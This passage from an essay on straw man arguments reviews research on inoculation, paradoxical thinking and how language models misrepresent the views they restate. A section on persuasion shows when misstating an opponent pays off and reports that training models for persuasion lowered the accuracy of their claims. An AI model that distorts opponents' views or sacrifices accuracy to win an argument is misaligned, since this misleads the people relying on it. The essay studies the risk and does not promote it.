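3. **Refutation.** The speaker explains what is wrong with these arguments.
4. **Resistance.** When people later meet a stronger attack, they remember the refutation or have thought of further reasons for their belief, and change their minds less.

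The second step requires no distortion. McGuire weakened a counterargument by mentioning it briefly and then answering it in a whole paragraph.

### Refuted arguments and new ones

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested inoculation theory on 168 students at the University of Illinois. McGuire chose four health beliefs that almost all of them took for granted, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability. They read messages of about 600 words and underlined the most important clause in each paragraph, which kept them reading closely without revealing that the messages were meant to persuade.

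A refutational message began by saying that the belief was obviously true but that one occasionally heard misguided attacks on it. It then named two of these attacks and refuted them in detail, for example that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. A supportive message instead gave two arguments for the belief. The attack argued at length against the belief, using either the two arguments that the student had just seen refuted or two others, for example that regular check-ups encourage hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor when they first feel ill.

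McGuire measured belief on a 15-point scale. Students who read nothing about a belief averaged 12.44. The table shows the averages after an attack for students who had first read defensive messages.

| Messages before the attack | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | n/a | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
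| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

(With no refutational message, every argument in the attack was new, so the first row repeats one figure.)

The attack, which presented counterarguments at length with apparently factual support, lowered belief by 2.5 points on its own. It had almost no effect on students who had first read a brief version of each counterargument with a refutation, and their average belief was not reliably different from that of students who had read nothing. Giving students the refutation after the attack also worked.

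The refutational message protected people against new arguments only when it was combined with a supportive message. Refutations had protected people against new arguments in two earlier studies by McGuire and a colleague, but in those studies the attack came two days or a week later, whereas this experiment took place within two hours. McGuire suggested that people need time to find reasons for a belief they have never had to defend. The supportive message gave them such reasons at once, which would explain why the combination worked.

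McGuire doubted that all of this would carry over to controversial topics. People who already know that others disagree with them don't need an objection to make them feel threatened, so they may benefit more from supportive arguments. The driving charge is controversial in this way, as are most political questions.

### How well inoculation holds up

John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 comparisons in a 2010 meta-analysis, many of them on more disputed topics. They found that inoculation worked better than no message by about 0.4 standard deviations and better than supportive messages by about 0.2. In O'Keefe's meta-analysis, refutational messages worked better than one-sided messages by about 0.16 on the same scale.

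They found no significant difference in resistance between attacks that used the refuted arguments and attacks that used new ones. Inoculation researchers call this umbrella protection, because refuting a few arguments seems to protect against others as well. Resistance was about as strong right after the message as some days later, which does not fit well with McGuire's idea that protection needs time to develop. It faded after about two weeks. People who felt more threatened did not resist more, although threat is supposed to start the process.

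The meta-analysis left out all of McGuire's own experiments because his reports contained too few statistics. In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues therefore repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire had run with Demetrios Papageorgis. In the new study, 679 students at three Dutch universities read about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. Two to seven days later, they read a strong attack on each belief. On the same 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among those who had read refutations, 2.22 among those who had read nothing and 2.40 among those who had read supportive messages.

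So inoculation reduced the damage by more than a third, but protected students much less than in McGuire's table, where protection was nearly complete. After the attack, inoculated students averaged 11.51 and students without a message 10.91. This 0.6-point difference is smaller than the difference between their losses because the inoculated students started slightly lower. For antibiotics alone, inoculation was not reliably better than no message, perhaps because the texts on this topic were 60 years old.

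Fransen and colleagues may also have affected the result by excluding 188 students whose belief was below 10 after the first session, when most of them had already read a message. If the refutational texts pushed more people below 10 than the other texts did, the exclusions would have removed some of the people for whom inoculation backfired.

### Inoculating against a technique

Much of the recent research tries to protect people against manipulation on any topic by teaching them to recognise techniques such as scapegoating or false dichotomies. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes the largest example, a 2022 field experiment that showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users in place of advertisements. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content, and each view cost about five cents.

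Fransen and colleagues point out that teaching people about a persuasion technique works differently from McGuire's method. McGuire's method refutes an argument, which gives people reasons to keep a particular belief. Learning about a technique helps people notice that a message is misleading, but the message may still influence what they believe.

Supporters of the charge could inoculate residents against an argument by telling them, "You will hear that the charge takes hours of pay from a cleaner on the minimum wage. She is exempt." Someone with no opinion on the charge could inoculate residents against the technique by saying, "People sometimes describe a proposal without its exceptions, so check whether it has any." The second warning would also help against supporters who misrepresent their critics.

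Researchers disagree about whether inoculation training makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. A person who rejects every news story will reject all the false ones without having learned which are false. As Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a 2023 reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that inoculation makes people more sceptical of news in general and no better at telling true stories from false ones. A second study, with its own data, found the same a year later. Supporters of the method have since analysed 33 of their own experiments and argue that the results show a real improvement in telling the two apart. Their analysis draws on more evidence than either critical study, though it comes from the people who developed the method.

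A lesson about straw men could go wrong in the same way, by making listeners distrust anyone who restates an opponent's view, even accurately. A good test of such a lesson would therefore include faithful restatements and check whether people still accept them.

### Where inoculation meets the weak man

Inoculation can look very much like a weak man. In both, people see someone refute an opposing argument that is easy to refute. The two differ in what people come to believe about the rest of the opposing case.

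Suppose many shopkeepers in the city fear losing customers who drive, and the leaflet says, "You may hear that the charge will hurt small shops. Most of their customers come on foot or by bus." If that is true, the leaflet accurately answers a real and important objection. It weakens the objection only by stating it briefly and answering it. Suppose instead that the leaflet warns about a man at the public meeting who called the charge the first step towards confiscating everyone's car. He did say this, and he is wrong, but readers who know of no other critics may think the opposition has no better arguments.

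McGuire's experiment included conditions close to both. When the attack used arguments that the students had already seen refuted, the refutational message had in effect previewed it faithfully. When the attack used new arguments, the message had answered only part of the opposing case and, like a weak man, left out the part that the students were about to meet. If umbrella protection makes people resist arguments that they have never seen answered, a critic could protect an audience against the other side's best arguments by refuting its worst ones.

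This is only an inference, because the arguments in McGuire's refutational messages were not the worse ones. Each pair of arguments was refuted for some students and new to others, so on average the refuted and new arguments were equally good. It is also hard to say how faithfully the messages represented actual opponents. Hardly anyone opposed these beliefs, and the messages attributed the objections to nobody in particular, which is how a hollow man argument usually begins. McGuire told the students afterwards that all the messages were propaganda, written without necessarily considering the evidence. One of the four beliefs was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis. Health authorities no longer recommend this for healthy people where the disease is rare, so inoculation would have helped the students hold on to a belief that doctors later gave up.

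A refuted counterargument could be too strong or too weak to build resistance. McGuire warned that it must be mild, since one that is too strong may persuade people before they reach the refutation. But a very silly argument poses no threat, so according to the theory it shouldn't motivate anyone to prepare a defence, and refuting a weak man should therefore give poor protection. The meta-analysis weakens that prediction, because people who felt more threatened did not resist persuasion more.

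A few experiments bear indirectly on whether the strength of a counterargument matters. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, varied the earlier attack on a controversial belief that people had to defend in a group, and the results supported their main prediction. In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty asked people to argue against a persuasive message and led some to think its arguments were strong and others to think they were weak. Only people who resisted a message they thought was strong became more certain of their original opinion. A critic who wants to leave an audience confident may therefore do better to answer an argument the audience respects, or to make a poor argument sound impressive before refuting it.

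No inoculation experiment appears to have varied how faithfully the refuted argument represents what opponents say, so it is unknown how people react when they hear a distorted version refuted and later meet the real one. They might dismiss the real argument because it sounds like one they have already heard refuted. They might also realise that the speaker misled them and become more open to the other side. In Younis's experiments, which support this second possibility, misrepresentation lowered trust even when listeners had no stake in the matter.

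An experiment could settle this. Each resident would receive a leaflet that refutes the critics' best argument, a poor argument that a critic really made, or a distorted version of the best one. A week later, all the residents would read the case against the charge in the critics' own words. The researchers would then measure residents' opinion of the charge and their trust in the leaflet's author.

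### Exaggerated arguments from a position's own side

An extreme version of a view can also damage that view without being refuted, if it seems to come from a supporter. In one technique based on this, which psychologists call paradoxical thinking, they give people a message that agrees with them but takes their view to an absurd conclusion, in the hope that they will back away from it and reconsider. A strong opponent of the driving charge might hear, "Quite right, nothing should ever slow a driver down. The council should knock down the primary school and widen the road." Arguing for the charge would probably make her defensive, whereas this remark leaves her to raise the objections herself.

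Most of the research comes from Israel. *Paradoxical Thinking Interventions* reviews a series of studies on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in which such messages moderated the attitudes of people with the firmest views, who are the least likely to be persuaded by ordinary counterarguments.

Daniella Yaffe, Omer Kochav and Uri Lifshin tried the method on attitudes to prostitution, in three experiments that Dolan (2026) describes in *The psychology of paradoxical thinking*. They recruited all their participants through Reddit. In the first experiment, 231 adults read one of four short articles with the same facts, including reported psychological harms, but different endings:

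- a moderate paradoxical article, which said that prostitution should be allowed because it gives women a way to make easy money;
- an extreme paradoxical article, which said that it should continue because men enjoy it and benefit from it;
- a negative article, which said that it must stop because of the harm it causes;
- a neutral article, which drew no conclusion.

The moderate article argued in favour of prostitution, but people who read it viewed prostitution less favourably than those who read the neutral or the negative article. The extreme article made no reliable difference.

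The second experiment, with 103 Hebrew-speaking Israelis and no neutral article, had the opposite result, with the extreme article producing the least favourable attitudes. Lifshin told Dolan that the team had not expected this and was surprised by how many people accepted the argument about easy money. Readers evidently disagree about which arguments are absurd, so someone who uses this method can give people a reason they find convincing. Lifshin warns that badly judged messages may strengthen the attitude they were meant to weaken.

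The third experiment compared the extreme article with the negative one among 97 people, to test whether the method works because readers reject the message. Those who disagreed more with the extreme article had less favourable attitudes to prostitution, and people with such attitudes were more willing to sign a petition for a ban. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because people who already disliked prostitution would disagree with an article defending it and be more willing to sign even if reading it had changed nothing. In the first two experiments, the articles did not directly change how many people were willing to sign, and the effect on the petition in the combined data was also indirect, through attitudes.

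The samples were small, the last two consisted mostly of men, and the researchers excluded many people who failed attention checks. The comparison with the neutral article in the first experiment is probably the most informative result, because participants were randomly assigned to the texts. Paradoxical thinking isn't needed to explain that result, though. Readers may simply have found the argument about easy money distasteful and held it against the position it was supposed to support.

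If so, a bad argument may hurt a position more when it seems to come from a supporter than when a critic attributes it to supporters. In Younis's dialogues, a critic's misrepresentation did not detectably change which charity people preferred. But those readers could see what the first speaker had said, while readers of the article about easy money saw no better case for legal prostitution. No single experiment has yet compared the two situations.

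## What language models know of the views they restate

A critic can produce a straw man without trying to win the argument. Someone who knows only one of the other side's reasons will present it as the whole case, and someone who thinks the other side is extreme will describe it that way. People make both mistakes, like the Democrats who thought that most Republicans opposed green products. Language models, which learn about people's views from text, can make the same mistakes.

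Suppose a resident asks a model why people oppose the driving charge. If the model has a narrow picture of the opponents, its answer might mention only their fears for the shops, leaving out the low-paid workers just above the threshold and the traffic that would move to other streets. A resident who wrote a reply to that answer would be attacking a weak man. If the model has a stereotyped picture, its answer might be that opponents care more about their cars than about clean air, and a reply to that would attack a straw man. Either could happen without anyone intending it.

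Researchers have found evidence of both faults, but only in models that were writing essays, answering survey questions or playing a voter. None of these researchers asked a model to refute the view it had described, so their results bear on the misstatement in a straw man but not on the attack that follows it.

### Five models with one argument

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the arguments that people and models make about the same questions. Most of the human essays came from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature in which several invited people answered the same question in a few hundred words each. The researchers used 195 of these debates, with 1,039 human essays. They gave only the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7.

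A judge model extracted each essay's main argument, meaning the overall claim it defends, and a list of the sub-arguments supporting it. It then compared the main arguments within a debate two at a time and gave each pair one of four labels:

- **equivalent**, if both make the same claim in different words;
- **strong overlap**, if they share a core claim but one of them adds to it;
- **weak overlap**, if they lean the same way but make different central claims;
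- **different**, as when one essay rejects carbon trading and another calls it the only workable climate policy.

Kim and colleagues count the first two labels as a match. Two of them labelled 100 pairs by hand to check the judge. On whether a pair matched, the judge agreed with each of them 93 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. It chose the same label as they did only about two-thirds of the time, but the main results don't depend on the finer distinctions between labels.

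An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. Large groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers compare groups at the same sample size. For a group of n arguments, where argument i matches dᵢ of the others, the unique rate in a sample of m arguments is:

Uₘ = (1/n) × Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Each fraction gives the probability that a random sample containing argument i contains no match for it, and the formula averages these probabilities over the whole group.

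Suppose a newspaper prints four letters against the driving charge. Two say that shops will lose customers, one says that the charge is hard on low-paid workers, and one objects to the cameras. In samples of two, the letters about workers and cameras never appear with a matching letter, so each scores 1. Each letter about shops is equally likely to be paired with any of the other three, two of which do not match it, so it scores 2/3. The average score is 83 per cent. In a sample of all four, the letters about shops always appear together and score 0, so the average falls to 50 per cent although the letters are the same.

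In samples of up to five, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made roughly this argument. Others wrote about hand-washing, advertising, religious purification and the futility of trying to control suburban life.

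The comparison makes the models look narrower than they are. Each model wrote as many essays as there were human writers, but the researchers reduced these to one representative argument per model, which hides any variety among a model's essays. Newspaper editors also presumably invite people who will disagree, and five ordinary readers would probably have repeated one another more. The models did somewhat better on longer essays from *Boston Review*, where 18.4 per cent of their arguments were unique, compared with 78.6 per cent of the human arguments. A similar gap appeared in six recent *Boston Review* forums. Several of these took place after some of the models' training data ended, so memorisation of the debates is unlikely to explain the gap.

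Seventy-seven per cent of the models' main arguments in the newspaper debates matched something a human writer had said. Most were therefore real arguments, and someone who treated one as the whole case would usually be attacking a weak man rather than a hollow man.

### Variety is not coverage

Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays at once and told it to vary the claims and supporting reasons as widely as possible. This task is closer to what a fair summary of a debate requires. The unique rate within each model's set rose to between 45 per cent for GPT and 82 per cent for Gemini, higher than the human writers' rate.

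Coverage, the share of the holders' reasons that a restatement contains, varied much less. Models typically recovered between 50 per cent (Claude) and 55 per cent (Gemini) of the distinct main arguments people had written. Gemini's essays were by far the most varied, but they covered barely more of the human arguments than the other models' essays did.

Together, the five models found 73.9 per cent of the human writers' arguments, including 98.1 per cent of those made by several writers but only 67.8 per cent of those made by just one. Consulting all five is therefore a fairly reliable way to find the main points of a debate, but the arguments they miss are not always obscure. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, one of the four human writers proposed raising the entrance fee, and none of the models did.

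Depending on the model, between 47.6 and 60.3 per cent of its varied main arguments had a counterpart in the human essays, so roughly half did not. The unmatched arguments are not necessarily hollow men, because the average debate had only about five human essays, too few to show that nobody holds a view. When the question was whether restaurants should keep salt shakers on their tables, three models argued for removing them to reduce people's salt intake. None of the six human writers said this, but it is a familiar public health argument. Researchers would have to search much more of what people have said on each question to find out which arguments are invented.

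The instructions also matter. The models were writing their own essays. If asked directly what opponents of a policy say, they might list more of the opponents' reasons.

### The reasons behind a known position

In a third version of the task, the researchers gave each model a human writer's main argument, an anonymous biography and a description of the writer's tone, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. This version comes closer than anything else in the study to restating a particular opponent's case.

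Knowing what a person concludes evidently does not tell a model why that person believes it. Researchers examined the sub-arguments of 62 people in 16 debates where people and models had already arrived at the same main argument. When a model had information about a writer, its essays matched 44 to 47 per cent of the writer's sub-arguments, surprisingly little more than the 37 to 44 per cent matched without that information. The share was 11 to 15 per cent when only equivalent sub-arguments were counted.

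The supporting points also differed in kind. People referred to the damage from Hurricane Sandy or called for bicycle lanes physically separated from cars. The models more often cited unnamed research or recommended that an institution be independent. A supporter of the driving charge might write that her bus takes forty minutes to cover two miles every morning, and a model might restate this as "congestion makes public transport less reliable". The restatement is accurate, but a critic could dismiss it much more easily than the original.

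On questions with two clear sides, the models also took strong positions less often than people did, in 63.4 per cent of essays compared with 76.1 per cent. Asking the models for variety brought their balance between the two sides very close to the human one, but raised the share of strong positions to only 66.4 per cent.

Training may contribute to this narrowness. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on people's preferences between answers. All six tended to prefer essays with a common main argument to essays with a unique one, although one evaluator's preference among human essays could have been due to chance. Using such scores as a reward would probably push a model further towards common arguments. The researchers did not train any models, so they can't say how much of the narrowness comes from such training.

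### Parties further apart than their voters

Language models tend to exaggerate rather than hedge when they describe political parties. People exaggerate in a similar way when they rely on the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut described by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People using this shortcut judge a group by the traits that set it apart rather than by those that most of its members have. For example, red hair comes to mind as typically Irish because about 10 per cent of people of Irish descent have it, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of people worldwide, even though most people of Irish descent don't.

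Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested six models for this tendency. They measured how representative an answer is of a party by dividing the share of that party's supporters who give it by the share of the other party's supporters who do. An answer that 10 per cent of Republicans and 2 per cent of Democrats give scores 5 for Republicans, even though 90 per cent of Republicans answer differently.

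The data came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people place themselves on scales of political opinion. On health insurance, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. The survey also asks people where they place each party, and the researchers asked each model that question 20 times. The table compares GPT-3.5 with the survey. Its last column shows the average distance between the parties across all nine questions that used a seven-point scale.

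| Who placed whom | Republicans on health insurance | Democrats on health insurance | Distance | Average distance, nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party supporters placing themselves | 4.90 | 3.10 | 1.80 | 1.13 |
| Survey respondents placing the parties | 5.13 | 2.88 | 2.25 | 1.52 |
| GPT-3.5 placing the parties | 6.90 | 2.30 | 4.60 | 3.70 |

Survey respondents somewhat exaggerated the distance between the parties, and GPT-3.5 more than tripled it. Jeoung and colleagues measure the exaggeration with γ (gamma), the amount by which a guess overshoots the real Republican average, divided by the real distance between the parties. On health insurance, GPT-3.5 overshot by 2.00 points and the real distance was 1.80, so γ was 1.11. For the survey respondents, it was 0.13.

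Over ten questions, γ averaged 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for Llama 3 8B, the lowest of the six models. The human respondents averaged 0.44, and most of that comes from one question about women's rights. The parties' supporters barely differed on it, so even a modest error produced a large ratio. Without that question, the respondents would look considerably more accurate.

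The comparison with voters' own answers is a little unfair. The models had to place "the Republican Party", whose leaders and programme may be further to the right than its voters. The survey data also cover several decades, while a model may describe the parties as they are now, after moving apart. The comparison with people who placed the same parties avoids only the first problem.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three corrective prompts. One explained the heuristic before asking the question, one asked the model to give reasons, and one showed the model its first answer with the explanation and asked it to revise. They measured the effect with another number, κ (kappa). They found the answer that most distinguished Republicans from Democrats in a model's replies, then divided its representativeness in those replies by the share of real Republicans who gave it. A high κ means the model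 relies heavily on an answer that few Republicans give.

Corrective prompts lowered GPT-4's score on the survey questions from 115 to between 25 and 33. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro also improved with every prompt. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B both started at 11, already below the 18 for the survey respondents' own answers, so there was little to correct. Qwen2.5 hardly changed, and Llama 3 8B got worse with two of the three prompts.

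These improvements do not necessarily mean that the models described the parties more accurately, because κ also falls if a model's repeated answers become more varied, even when their average is no closer to the truth. A reader who sees only one answer would then get a less predictable description of Republicans that is no more accurate.

### Knowing the order but not the distance

A model may exaggerate because it has learned which party goes further but not how far. Attia and Chudziak point out in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) that political writing compares parties much more often than it measures them. They tested seven models on eight parties in Japan and South Korea, using data on how much of each party's election manifesto dealt with each of ten issues.

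The models correctly identified which of four parties put the most emphasis on an issue 58.1 per cent of the time, while always naming the same party would have scored 22.2 per cent. When they had to rate one party's emphasis on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4 per cent of the time, and always choosing the same level would have scored 37.9 per cent. Their accuracy rose to 95.6 per cent when the prompt contained the correct levels, but this mainly shows that they could interpret the scale, since they only had to copy the answer.

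The study supports this explanation for Jeoung and colleagues' results only indirectly, because it concerns how much a party writes about an issue rather than which side it takes. But a model asked to describe opponents of the driving charge could easily have the same problem. It would know that opponents worry more about drivers than supporters do, but would have to guess how much more.

### Voters who are too much alike

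A stereotype also makes the members of a group seem too similar. Many researchers now ask models to answer surveys as particular simulated people, called personas. A persona is often just a short list of facts, such as age, education and political party.

The answers such personas give match their political views much more closely than real people's answers do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles in an American survey, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5 per cent for people and up to 67 per cent for models.

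Newer models have the same problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), political party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in personas' answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models tested, so the problem does not seem to disappear in more capable models. However, it answered all the questions for a persona together, which may have made the answers more consistent with each other.

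Opponents of the driving charge might include a cyclist who finds the exemption too complicated and a shopkeeper who voted for the council that proposed it. A model that infers people's opinions from their politics will leave both out, though its description could still be right about the average opponent.

Telling a model which party it belongs to also changes what it rejects. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o that it was a Republican. Its agreement with Republican statements rose by 2.43 points on a scale from −3 to 3, and its agreement with Democratic statements fell by 2.97. They did not put the statements to real Republicans, so the experiment can't show whether either change exaggerated Republicans' views.

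### Errors that depend on the party

A model could have a reasonable picture of what a group believes but a poor one of how its members respond to arguments. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested this with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters read balanced briefings on five policy areas and discussed them. Before and after the event, the voters rated statements about the other party's supporters, such as that "those people" do not know enough. Most of the statements were critical, and the ratings fell by an average of 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so the voters had become slightly less hostile.

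Wali and Tayyab built personas from 13 facts about each voter and gave the personas the same briefings. With GPT-5.1, the personas' hostility rose by 0.50 points. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, it fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points, five to seven times as much as among the real voters. With DeepSeek V3, it barely changed.

In a further test, the errors depended on whether the statements named the persona's own party or the opposing one. After the briefing, GPT-5.1's personas judged the opposing party 0.24 points more harshly and their own party 1.09 points less harshly. Gemini's personas did the opposite, judging the opposing party 0.34 points less harshly, which is close to what the real voters did, and their own party 0.42 points more harshly.

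Wali and Tayyab conclude that both models relied on stereotypes instead of reasoning from the briefing, with GPT-5.1 assuming that partisans dislike their opponents and Gemini assuming that they favour their own side. This explanation fits GPT-5.1 well but doesn't fit Gemini, because higher ratings on critical statements about one's own party suggest the reverse of favouritism.

The size of the changes is also hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both models, more than three times the change that the whole event produced in real people. This makes GPT-5.1's increase after the political briefing more striking, but much of Gemini's decrease may have had nothing to do with politics. The real voters had also met and talked with people from the other party, which may have softened them more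 than the reading did.

If the errors differ in this way, no single correction will work for every model. Telling a model to assume that partisans are less hostile than they seem might improve GPT-5.1's account of how partisans see their opponents but make Claude's worse.

### Personas with life stories

Giving a language model more information about a person can make the persona it adopts more realistic. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deep personas, where the model answers as a member of a group would, from shallow ones, where it answers as outsiders imagine a member would. A critic who relies on a stereotype describes an opponent in the same way as a shallow persona.

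To create deeper personas, the researchers had language models invent long interviews in which a person talks about their life. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The researchers produced about 41,000 of these stories and matched them to real survey respondents by characteristics such as age, education and party. They then tested whether the personas saw their own party and the other party as real partisans do.

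In one survey, Americans rated both parties' supporters on traits such as morality and intelligence. Democrats rated Democrats 1.63 points higher than Republicans did, and Republicans rated Republicans 1.61 points higher than Democrats did. When the model Mistral Small simulated the respondents from only a short list of facts about each person, the gaps were 0.05 and 0.12, so its answers showed almost none of the hostility between the parties. With life stories, the gaps were 1.02 and 1.07. Short personas can therefore make partisans look too mild as well as too extreme.

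A different method, in which GPT-4o first wrote expert-style reflections on each life story, produced gaps of 1.26 and 1.49, closer to the real ones. But its personas resembled each other too much, which can't be seen from the averages alone. Relative to the spread of the answers, the difference between the parties was 3.6 for Democrats and 3.8 for Republicans, compared with 2.2 and 2.3 among real people.

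Kang and colleagues also asked what partisans think the other side thinks of them. Real partisans overestimate how extreme the other side's ratings are. With short descriptions, Llama 3.1's answers underestimated this for both parties, but with life stories they overestimated it, as real partisans do. In a test with Mistral Small, longer stories improved the match between personas and people. Filtering out contradictions also helped, reducing the remaining mismatch by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans.

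The personas only rated groups on scales, so a better match does not show that they would give the same reasons as real partisans. Kim and colleagues gave their models a biography and the writer's actual conclusion, but the models still missed more than half of the supporting arguments. These biographies were far shorter than Kang and colleagues' life stories, and nobody has yet tested whether longer ones would help a model find the missing arguments.

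## What models do when told to win an argument

A model with a narrow or stereotyped picture of people who oppose the driving charge can misdescribe them even when a resident asks a neutral question. Telling the model to win an argument might make this worse. Researchers could test this by asking a model to explain the opponents' case to a curious resident, asking the same model for an essay that defeats that case, and comparing both texts with what opponents say.

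Nobody appears to have published this comparison, or even a count of the straw men in persuasive essays by current models. The indirect evidence comes from fallacy counts, debates between models, large persuasion experiments and a study of one phrase in scientific papers. It suggests that persuasion can reduce accuracy and that some situations make models more combative, but it doesn't show that telling models to win makes them misrepresent their opponents' arguments.

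### When a straw man pays off

A speaker who only wants to win has a reason to misstate an opponent if the distorted view is easier to refute and the judges are unlikely to notice. Suppose an unnoticed straw man raises the chance of winning by g, a noticed one lowers it by c, and the judges notice with probability p. The straw man then helps on average if

(1 − p) × g > p × c

or, put differently, if p is less than g / (g + c). When the gain and the cost are equal, a straw man helps as long as judges notice it less than half the time.

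When readers have never seen the council's proposal, p is close to zero, so even a small gain could lead training to favour the story about the hospital cleaner. A prompt could have a similar effect without such training. Models learn from campaign speeches and opinion columns, whose writers sometimes misstate each other's views, and a request for the most persuasive essay possible may lead a model to write the same way.

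Other factors may discourage straw man arguments. In Younis's experiments, misrepresentation lowered trust and did not detectably increase persuasiveness, so g may be close to zero when readers can see the original. Judges are more likely to notice a misrepresentation when the opponent can reply. A capable model may have a good answer to the real objection, and so gain little by distorting it. Developers also train models to be honest, so a restatement that a rater recognises as false could lower the reward.

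When a rater reads two essays and picks the better one, the choice doesn't reflect any harm the speaker later suffers from losing trust over a straw man. Training on such choices would therefore penalize straw men too little.

### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments with language models. The researchers had 19 models talk to 76,977 people about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made. Training a model for persuasion raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing the prompt raised it by up to 27 per cent. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

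This is good evidence that pressure to persuade can lower accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about straw men, because the claims covered every kind of fact. A model can get the number of buses wrong and still describe its opponents accurately.

A fact-check would also miss weak man arguments, because the quotations in them are accurate. If a developer penalised false claims while still rewarding persuasion, a model might switch from straw men to weak men and look more honest in a fact-check.

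### Fallacies in short arguments

Programs that write counterarguments existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. A 2018 system by Xinyu Hua and Lu Wang built arguments from key phrases, and a 2019 system called Candela added control over their style (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024, *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*). Mouchel and colleagues knew of no earlier work that approached argument generation through logical fallacies.

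Researchers asked three models to argue for or against each of 100 topics, then had GPT-4 check the arguments for 13 kinds of fallacy. GPT-4 found a fallacy in 21 per cent of the arguments by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, 38 per cent of those by Mistral and 55 per cent of those by Llama 2. When the prompt explained fallacies, gave two examples and told the models to avoid them, the rates fell to 14, 18 and 21 per cent respectively.

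One of the 13 kinds is the "fallacy of extension". A worked example in *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argument tasks, explains it as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's position, which makes it another name for a straw man. Mouchel and colleagues tested six versions of Llama 2 and six of Mistral on 400 topics each. GPT-4 classified none of the 4,800 resulting arguments as fallacies of extension. Most of the fallacies it found were faulty generalisations.

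We can learn very little about straw men from that zero, because the design would have hidden them. The arguments were only about 5 to 20 words long, and the prompts contained no opponent's statement for a model to distort. An argument such as "Opponents just want to drive everywhere, so the council should ignore them" would fit the length, but a judge model given only that argument can't determine whether it is unfair.

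GPT-4 may also have given some straw men a different label. A straw man could count as a "fallacy of relevance", because refuting a view the opponent doesn't hold is irrelevant to their actual view. When the researchers classified 200 arguments themselves, they used that label more often than GPT-4 did. Hired annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels in 95.5 per cent of cases, but they only had to accept or reject a given label, which is easier than finding a fallacy unaided.

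### Alternatives that nobody defends

A hollow man can be as short as half a sentence. A supporter might call the charge "a transport policy rather than a punishment for owning a car", which rejects a view without saying who holds it. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied such sentences in papers on natural language processing, the field that produces language models. They count the rejected alternative as a straw man if no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend it, so a contrast between two methods that people use doesn't count.

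"Rather than" appeared about seven times as often in 1,821 papers from 2026 as in 4,744 papers from 2019. Nobody knows how much of the 2026 text came from language models, so the researchers also had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. A judge model then rated a sample of the "rather than" sentences on how favourably they presented the rejected alternative.

| Papers | "Rather than" per 1,000 words | Rejected alternative presented unfavourably |
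|---|---|---|
| Published in 2019 | 0.13 | 42% |
| Published in 2026 | 0.99 | 55% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.08–0.28 | 57% |
| Written by GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62–1.80 | 64% |
| Written by GPT-6-sol | 1.98–2.24 | 73% |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75–1.03 | 51% |

(The ranges are for first drafts. The lower figure is for papers based on abstracts from 2019, and the higher one for those from 2026.)

GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table, used the phrase about as rarely as writing from 2019 did, so the habit seems to be recent. Among the newer models, GPT-6-sol was much harsher about the alternatives it rejected than Claude Opus 5.5, which was no harsher than the published papers whose titles and abstracts it was given.

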